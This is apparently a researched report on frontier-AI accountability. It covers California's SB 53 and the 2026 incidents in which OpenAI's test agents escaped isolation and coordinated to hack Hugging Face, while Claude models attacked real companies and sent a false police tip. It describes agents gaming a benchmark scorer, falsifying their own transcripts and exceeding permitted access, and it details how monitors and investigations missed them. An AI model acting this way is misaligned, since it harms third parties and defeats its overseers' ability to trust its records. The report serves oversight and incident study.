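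The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

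| What a large developer must do | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Review it at least once a year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days | The public |
| Publish a transparency report on each new or substantially changed model | Before or at release | The public |
| Summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
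| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Disclose an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, protects its models from theft and uses outside assessors. The transparency report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information can serve as the report. Developers may remove details from the published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

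The law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption could help OpenAI if the state accused it of misleading the public about GPT-5.3-Codex. It would help less against the Midas Project's main charge, because the separate duty to follow the framework has no good-faith exception.

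California requires developers to report critical incidents. These include injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model or its developer loses control of it, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The public can't obtain these reports through the state's public records law, but from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary each year.

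Employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks may report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company, and developers may not punish or silence them for doing so. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Employees outside safety roles do not get these protections, but California's general whistleblower law still covers them.

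Under this law, only the Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking the publication, reporting and honesty rules or for failing to follow its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold and a smaller share for larger companies. A watchdog such as the Midas Project can publish an allegation but can't take it to court under this law.

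If SB 53 had applied in 2025, xAI's release of Grok 4 without a card would probably have broken it, provided the company and model were large enough. Google's case would have been more arguable, because the law does not count a model as deployed if a developer gives it to others mainly to develop or evaluate it. Google might have said that this covered an experimental version, but that would have been hard to argue about a model that ordinary people were using.

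### What the law leaves unchecked

SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check the results, and releases do not need state approval. A developer must explain how it uses outside evaluators and how far they were involved in assessing a model, but it could apparently satisfy that rule by truthfully stating that none took part. A company that honestly reports a score from a badly designed test may comply fully with the law even if its safety conclusion is wrong.

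Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that the law sets a very low floor, because a company can adopt any voluntary plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. Punishing broken promises could also encourage developers to make vaguer ones, because breaches of specific promises are the easiest to spot.

OpenAI has since designated a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its official framework under the California law. OpenAI (2026) announced it on May 28, 2026, to show how the company's practices meet that law and European rules. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework, including for practices that go beyond its legal duties. The new document's sections on cyber capability and safety measures omit the disputed rule and commit OpenAI to "appropriate safety mitigations" suited to a model's capabilities and deployment.

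OpenAI had reasons to write a separate document, since the laws define severe harm differently and the European rules require their own summary. But if the newer wording had applied in February, outsiders would have found it much harder to accuse the company of breaking it. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its designated framework, not every safety policy it publishes, so any case over GPT-5.3-Codex would depend partly on which document had that status when OpenAI released the model.

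### How well companies disclose and keep promises

The three releases attracted attention because someone was looking for a particular document, but broader surveys suggest that missing information is common. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight promises they had made in 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%.

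A company that kept a promise but published no evidence of it would lose points, so a score of 53% does not mean that the companies broke almost half of their promises. The average for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had strong security that they did not want to describe to potential thieves. The study is better evidence of how little outsiders can confirm than of what companies do, so Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments require disclosures that others can verify.

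The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published that December by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored companies on a wider range of information, including training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had added new questions and companies, so part of the fall reflects changes to the test rather than less openness. The index also doesn't measure whether the information companies disclose is true.

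In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the grades relied largely on public documents, plus a survey that only five companies completed. xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its graders share that concern, so the grades partly reflect their views on how much safety work is enough. Readers can more easily verify which companies have published a safety framework or a system card, because they can look for the documents.

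## The Hugging Face intrusion and the investigation that followed

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, hundreds of AI agents (models that use tools and act for long periods on their own) reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. Anyone can notice a missing model card on release day, but outsiders may never hear of a failure inside a developer's own test environment unless it harms someone else, as this one did.

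Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI admitted its agents' role five days later. On August 26 it published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page investigation the same day, according to Fortune (2026). METR and Redwood Research relied on OpenAI for nearly all their evidence, and OpenAI set the scope of their investigation.

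### From the first warnings to the admission

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test without the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its products. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions.

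| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | During training, agents left each other messages and reached the internet | An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent do both |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service | The security team knew, but the leaders in charge of the response did not grasp that agents were communicating |
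| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations | OpenAI |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the breach | The public, though nobody had identified the attacker |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected its data | OpenAI did not suspect its own agents |
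| July 19 | A security alert revealed agents at work inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI saw no link to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | The two companies compared evidence | Both knew that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI published its first statement | The public |

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI system gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials over a weekend. The company logged more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and reported the incident to law enforcement, but it did not know which model the system ran on.

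According to OpenAI's technical report, the link emerged after OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials on July 20 among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. The staff warned Hugging Face to replace the credentials, but it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. Hugging Face had also come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, although OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found the name or understood what it meant.

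The agents had run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They had also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". That was true of the July 19 alert, but the alert concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI and came six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. A reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught the attack on its own.

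In June, OpenAI's openness about Sol's cheating partly reassured METR that the company would notice worse misbehaviour. OpenAI's staff noticed signs of such misbehaviour three times before the attack on Hugging Face, but each time the company either let the tests continue or restarted them within days. OpenAI now concedes that some of these signs should have prompted an earlier response.

### What OpenAI had told the public before July

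In February, OpenAI had disclosed in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that it monitored internal use of its coding tool after the fact. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company monitored the chains of thought in many training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but not in its hacking tests with the safeguards turned off. A reader of the system card might have assumed that this riskier work was similarly monitored.

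The card had also included a warning sign, a simulated attack in which GPT-5.3-Codex deleted the alerts it had set off. In the dispute with the Midas Project that followed, OpenAI argued that its framework required misalignment safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy. The July agents kept up an attack for days with no human directing them. OpenAI could hardly use the same defence for the models in this test, though this doesn't settle the February dispute, which concerned an older model.

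In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI said that it ran its benchmarks in "a highly isolated environment" where models could use the network only to install software. OpenAI had designed the environment that way, but staff had seen an agent reach the internet in May, and on July 5 they had found agents in control of the service that supplied the software. OpenAI mentioned neither event in that statement. It described the May activity in August, at the Black Hat security conference and in its technical report.

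OpenAI also changed how it described the main model. On July 21 the company called it a "pre-release model", which suggests a product on its way to customers. A week later OpenAI said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

### Pressure for an outside account

Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, called the first statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", as quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 24, AI executives were demanding more details and neither company had disclosed exactly when the attack took place. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating.

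ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, and for the details of the hack so that others in the industry could study them. As head of the company that was attacked, he could ask publicly and expect an answer, but he had no power to inspect OpenAI's records.

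METR proposed a more formal process in a post covered by The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. AI companies would log every serious case of an agent acting against its users' or developers' intentions, and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them closely. METR had already documented 44 such cases across four companies in May, so it regarded the Hugging Face attack as part of a wider problem.

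METR wanted investigators to establish what happened, including which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also wanted them to explain why it happened by tracing the behaviour to particular training runs, and to judge whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thought a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

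### The terms of the investigation

On July 29, METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI on a narrower investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood, joined them under a contract with METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but after they raised questions about gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back for two more two-day visits. METR charged no fee but accepted free API credits, and the team used about $400,000 worth.

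The seven agreed questions were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI had requested the last question. All seven concern the agents, and none covers what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June or why they let the tests continue.

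OpenAI said it set the period as June 26 to July 13 because agents first gained administrator control of the internal service on June 26 and made their last significant attack on Hugging Face on July 13. Almost all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. Those limits are reasonable for a study of the Hugging Face attack, but they left out two important developments. The agents had begun using message boards in May, and by July 19 they had taken administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research network. On July 19, agents running on another internal model also regained administrator access to the software service by using material that earlier agents had left behind. That model came from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, but OpenAI says the two were distinct models with different later training.

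The agreement also excluded the extent of the security damage, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation and its plans to prevent another incident. The outsiders did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their task did not include checking its claims.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outsiders' report, except a general description of the scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues state on the first page that, apart from cuts disclosed in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The statement is informative because the team would have had to change it if OpenAI had insisted on an important cut and the two sides could not agree on how to describe it.

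OpenAI limited the public report to 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, to protect its intellectual property. The team's private report to OpenAI had more than 100, so the public version paraphrases some of them in curly brackets. OpenAI also cut some information about how it had trained and used the main model.

| What METR said investigators need | What the team got |
|---|---|
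| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or environments for reconstructing events | About 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the main message board, but no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
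| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed questions |
| For a deeper inquiry, experiments that remove parts of the training data | Outside the agreed questions |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site between July 29 and August 16 |

OpenAI had shut down the main model, encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it left the team unable to test how the model would behave in a slightly different situation.

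### What the outsiders found

OpenAI's first statement described what "the models" did, without mentioning that separate agents had worked together. Wijk and colleagues found large-scale cooperation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. On July 8 one of them set up what became the main message board, and about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there by July 13. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly.

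The agents divided up the work. During its active periods, one agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Others recruited agents that had little computing budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would help the rest, even though the recruits would probably fail their own tasks as a result. A few agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes agents that called the attack unethical in their reasoning and left the board.

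The outsiders also disagreed with the first reports about the motive. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had said in July that its models broke in to obtain test solutions, and The Decoder and others repeated this.

In each task, an agent has to retrieve a piece of data called a flag to prove that it broke into the target. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. However, some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. They therefore looked for ways to make a fake success look real, and hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show what the scorer checked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so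 the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

In its August account, OpenAI came closer to this explanation. It still calls looking up solutions online a primary driver of the attack, but accepts that most of the agents already had their flags and were worried about the scorer. If agents were only after the answers, a developer could reduce the danger by keeping answers off the internet. But an agent trying to fool the scorer also has a reason to attack anything that might reveal how the scorer works, and to falsify the evidence of what it did.

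Both reports blame ExploitGym's impossible tasks. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the benchmark's creators that about 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, or 22% of the benchmark, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified had distorted models' scores, while those in ExploitGym gave very persistent agents problems they could solve only by cheating.

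### Evidence that the agents had altered

To fool the scorer, the agents tampered with their own transcripts, which were also the investigators' main evidence. Some made a transcript show one command while they ran another. In one case, the agent appeared to run a command that should have returned "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found false entries like this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of those they evaluated.

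All the false entries the team found were small tests and easy to recognise. But their automated search missed others, including some by the agent that had started the message board. More skilful tampering would be harder to detect. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts. Earlier estimates were about 50%, but they used looser criteria and also counted other ways of tampering with the scorer. In every case the team saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving the scorer rather than people.

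The team could partly check the transcripts against the message board. They took a random sample of 100 messages and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of it. The rest was missing because container resets had wiped parts of the record and some transcripts stopped early. A sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of several percentage points, but the result is good evidence that OpenAI had not handed over a small, flattering selection. This evidence applies best to the third visit, because for the first two the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion.

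The volume of evidence was also a problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and a person reading 300 words a minute would need about a working week for each million, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Sol's cyber filters interfered at first, and OpenAI switched them off for the team. Hugging Face had no such help in July, when filters on commercial models blocked its attempts to analyse the attack, so it used an open model on its own computers.

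Sol made mistakes that the team did not catch for some time. It also tended to take the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second Sol agent, which the team had review the episode, suggested that the first may have made the behaviour sound too serious, partly because other agents on the message board had approved it.

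Agents running on Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not notice Sol lying in its analysis, but acknowledge they might have missed it. Another company's model might have had less in common with the agents under investigation, but using one could have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor. The team spot-checked Sol's work by hand where they could. Their broad findings, such as the existence of the board and the attack, don't depend on Sol's analysis, since OpenAI and Hugging Face confirmed them separately. Their descriptions of individual agents' reasoning are less certain.

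### What only OpenAI has examined

OpenAI investigated why its agents behaved this way by reviewing a training run that contributed to the main model. It found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common as the run went on. Training had rewarded some of the cheating, which may have taught the model to use similar methods in the July tests. This explanation is plausible and unflattering to OpenAI, but METR and Redwood had no chance to check it.

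OpenAI also says that the instructions and harness it uses for ChatGPT can reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. It says its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The claim about monitors offers limited reassurance. During its review, OpenAI adjusted a monitor to catch the kinds of behaviour it now knew had occurred, and it is unclear from OpenAI's account whether the current system includes those adjustments. If it does, the result comes partly from testing a monitor on the same case used to adjust it. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. A security tool raised an alert on June 27, but staff let the evaluation continue.

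OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule directly addresses the failure in June, but the public must again rely on OpenAI's word for whether staff follow it. The security company CrowdStrike helped with OpenAI's own investigation, but as a contractor hired by OpenAI's lawyers to assist them, not as an independent investigator.

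### Was the investigation independent?

Critics argued that three people with a few days on site could not adequately investigate such a large incident. They objected to the narrow date range, the seven questions, the missing model and the use of Sol to investigate other Sol agents. Some refused to call the report independent, because OpenAI could remove text from it and decide whether to invite METR back after another incident. They thought OpenAI had gained good publicity from the report without submitting to a real outside investigation.

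Wijk and colleagues had already disclosed most of these limits. In the report's defence, they point out that OpenAI was open with them, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and kept adding data after they found gaps. They call the exercise an excellent precedent. But they admit in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. This concern affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

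The footnote comes close to documenting the pressure on assessors that *Frontier AI Auditing* had described without an example. Readers can't tell from it which passages the team would have written differently, or whether the changes made OpenAI look better. OpenAI's feedback also led the team to change the report's emphasis and tone. The statement about redactions doesn't help readers judge those changes, because it covers the information OpenAI removed, not how the team presented the rest.

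The terms did not prevent unwelcome findings. The team contradicted OpenAI's original account of the motive, reported that agents had falsified records, and listed the events it could not examine. On the seven agreed questions, its report is better evidence than OpenAI's alone, because the team read the raw material and had less reason to protect the company. The critics are right about everything outside those questions. The agreement let the team independently examine the agents but not OpenAI's own conduct, so the account of what OpenAI's staff knew before July 11 comes entirely from OpenAI.

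METR is concerned about future invitations because developers are free to refuse outside investigations. Some critics want outside investigators to have powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which can investigate plane crashes without the airline's consent. An investigator with such powers could have asked why the evaluation continued after June 27 and published the answer without OpenAI's approval. But forcing companies to cooperate might make them more guarded. Nine OpenAI researchers spoke to METR's team at short notice, and they might have said less if their answers could be used against OpenAI in court.

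## Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed after OpenAI's

Two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. By the next day, it had found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations, in attacks going back to April. Anthropic had held the transcripts for months without noticing the break-ins, and the two victims it managed to reach that July hadn't noticed them either. Over the next two months, incidents at Meta and Google became public, along with another at OpenAI.

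### An open connection in a closed test

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, explains how the attacks happened. The models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a machine on a made-up network and retrieve hidden data. Irregular, a security company that has also tested OpenAI's models, had built the environments. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic's instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the data, which would have mattered much less on a closed network.

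Three models reached real systems in different ways:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** could not reach its fictional target, but found a real company with the same name. In four separate runs it attacked that company, took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of customer or business records.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to reach more of that company's systems.
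- **An internal research model** scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that the company was real.

PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, but Anthropic didn't learn of the attack until it searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access. It started the search on July 23 and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It identified the three incidents on July 24 and notified Irregular and the victims on July 27, although it was still trying to reach one of them when it published.

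Six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding a break-in, so occasional spot checks would probably have missed them. Checking whether the machines could reach the internet would have exposed the fault without anyone reading a transcript. Anthropic concedes that such a check, or live monitoring of the tests, could have revealed the problem sooner.

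### The incident that the first search missed

The AI agents Anthropic used for the July search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering material for an outside investigation that METR had not yet begun. The transcripts showed a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported on September 9 that the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

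Using Claude to review its own transcripts raises the same concern as METR's use of Sol to investigate Sol. Anthropic found that one type of new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the PyPI attack. Mythos 5 had repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the attack as doing no real harm. The larger search did find that attack, but an AI reviewer could miss others for the same reason.

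The September report also corrected Anthropic's July explanation. At the time, the company said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed their targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It attributes the attacks partly to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

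Anthropic tested this by resampling, which means running a model again from a chosen point in a transcript, sometimes after changing the evidence it sees. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer outputs without the earlier conversation were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

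Resampling also weakened the most reassuring part of the July report. In that report, Anthropic stressed that its newest model stopped once it realised its target was real, and took this as a hopeful sign about more advanced models. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again only about 5.5% of the time. Anthropic now says the original outcome may have been lucky. In September, Anthropic also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records during its attack, which the company had not mentioned in July.

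Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added a simulated exercise that can be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The rates in ordinary use are probably much lower, because the exercise used an automated tester to try to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated.

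### False forms and a false police tip

Anthropic disclosed less serious incidents a month later, on October 9. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models misusing outside websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, but outsiders can't easily check that judgement because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request.

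Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives several examples. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found and used a flaw in the university's server to run commands and finish its calculations. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after losing access to the practice copy. Mythos 5 took access tokens from the settings of a local government's property map and used them to query data that normally costs money.

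A police force published its own account of one incident. Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages when it reached a site about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. On July 18 it sent the police a false tip, claiming to "recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The webpage had not described a suspect. The police department's system marked the message as spam, and nobody passed it to investigators.

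Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police in the week of October 5. The department called the delay "unacceptable". In its September report, Anthropic had ruled out only further incidents of similar or worse severity, so the report was not exactly wrong. But a reader could easily have concluded from the search of 481 million transcripts that there was nothing else to report.

### Meta, Google and the Medicare portal

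On August 5, six days after Anthropic's first report, Meta made a statement about an incident of its own. In September, Google confirmed an incident during a test in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. Anthropic, Meta and Google all used the same contractor, Irregular.

If the contractor Irregular set up several customers' tests the same way, one wrong assumption about internet access could have affected them all, and one customer's discovery would have given the others good reason to check. A shared setup would also make the incidents weaker evidence of an industry-wide problem. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in environments built by Irregular, so they may reflect one recurring fault in the setup as much as four separate lapses. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned after Anthropic's July report that two companies' disclosures in nine days did not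 establish an industry pattern.

The further incident at OpenAI occurred on June 18, when an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on September 10. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack would not have covered it, because the period they agreed on with OpenAI began on June 26.

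| Incident | When it happened in 2026 | When the developer knew | When the public knew | What prompted disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: break-in by an early Opus 4.6 | January | August | September 9 | Gathering transcripts for METR | 6 to 8 months to discovery; 7 to 8 months to publication |
| Anthropic: three break-ins | From April | July 24 | July 30 | OpenAI's disclosure | 85 to 114 days to discovery for the earliest, then 6 days |
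| Google: incident in a test | May | Unknown | September | Wall Street Journal report | 3 to 5 months until the public knew |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | June 18 | August | Unknown; the government knew by September 10 | Unknown | 44 to 74 days to discovery; 84 days until OpenAI told the government |
| Anthropic: false police tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 9 | Anthropic's new regular reports on model behaviour | 72 days to discovery, then 11 days |
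| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | August 5 | Unknown | Unknown |

For Anthropic's first three break-ins, nearly all the delay came before the company knew anything was wrong. Better monitoring would address that kind of delay, but a company that notices an attack quickly and says nothing needs a stronger reason to disclose. The dates for Google don't show whether it was slow to notice or slow to disclose. OpenAI took at least six weeks to learn of the Medicare incident and then between 10 and 40 days to tell the Australian government.

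### Self-scrutiny or unread records

These disclosures could be a sign that companies are willing to examine themselves. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet about its first three break-ins for some time, since no victim had contacted it. It published within a week of finding them, widened its search and corrected its account in ways that made its models look worse. Other organisations checked their records too. METR (2026) said on August 31 that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

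But these companies already had the records, and Anthropic searched its own only after a rival's models attacked someone. Anthropic was testing how well Claude could hack, so it presumably scored the runs. It ran these tests from January to July without noticing that some targets were real. Its instructions ruled out internet access, but a single warning sign in the transcripts, such as a model registering an account on a public website, could have prompted someone to check the connection.

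Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about the failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta only because the companies chose to disclose them. They were promoting a bill in Congress that would license outside bodies to verify companies' safety work. They overlook how much Hugging Face had discovered for itself, and they wrote before the Wall Street Journal's report on Google. Victims and journalists can expose an incident without the developer's help, but they are an unreliable check because victims may not notice an attack, as happened with Claude's attacks.

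The evidence so far suggests that Anthropic was candid once it looked, but that its routine monitoring before July did not work. It is harder to judge the other companies, because so few of the dates are public. Four kinds of evidence would help:

- **Incidents found without prompting.** Incident logs of the kind METR proposed, if they went back before July 21, would show whether a company had been finding such cases by itself, or had begun looking only after OpenAI's disclosure.
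- **Time to discovery for new incidents.** Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's action and alerts a person if the model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. If it works, Anthropic should discover similar incidents almost immediately. The false police tip doesn't test this, because Claude sent it before Anthropic announced the change.
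- **Searches that found nothing.** METR published its clean initial result. When a developer says nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it searched and found nothing, found something and kept it private, or never looked.
- **The accuracy of the search.** Anthropic's first search found three of its four known break-ins, or 75%, and the true share is lower if others remain undiscovered. An outside body could measure this better by hiding staged break-ins among a company's transcripts and counting how many its search finds.

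Hidden test cases would be especially useful because a company can search millions of files and still miss the important ones. They would also show whether an AI reviewer too readily accepts another model's justifications for bad behavior.

### METR's investigation of the break-ins

By September 9, METR had signed an agreement to investigate all four of Anthropic's break-ins. Anthropic says the agreement gives METR wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. In July, Anthropic had also said it was discussing giving METR access to run the relevant models. METR could not run the main model in its investigation of OpenAI.

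Eight weeks from September 9 would have ended on November 4. METR published a report on Anthropic on November 5, but it was about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents, and METR does not appear to have published any findings on those yet.

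METR could check Anthropic's explanation of why the models kept attacking, especially the claim that newer models are safer. It could also help establish how well the company had been examining itself. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the open internet connection before the July search. Older transcripts and staff interviews could show whether anyone had seen warning signs earlier and what they did about them.

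## Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

METR's investigation of Anthropic followed an incident, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models whether or not anything has gone wrong. It needs a developer's consent to test a model before release.

### Access by agreement

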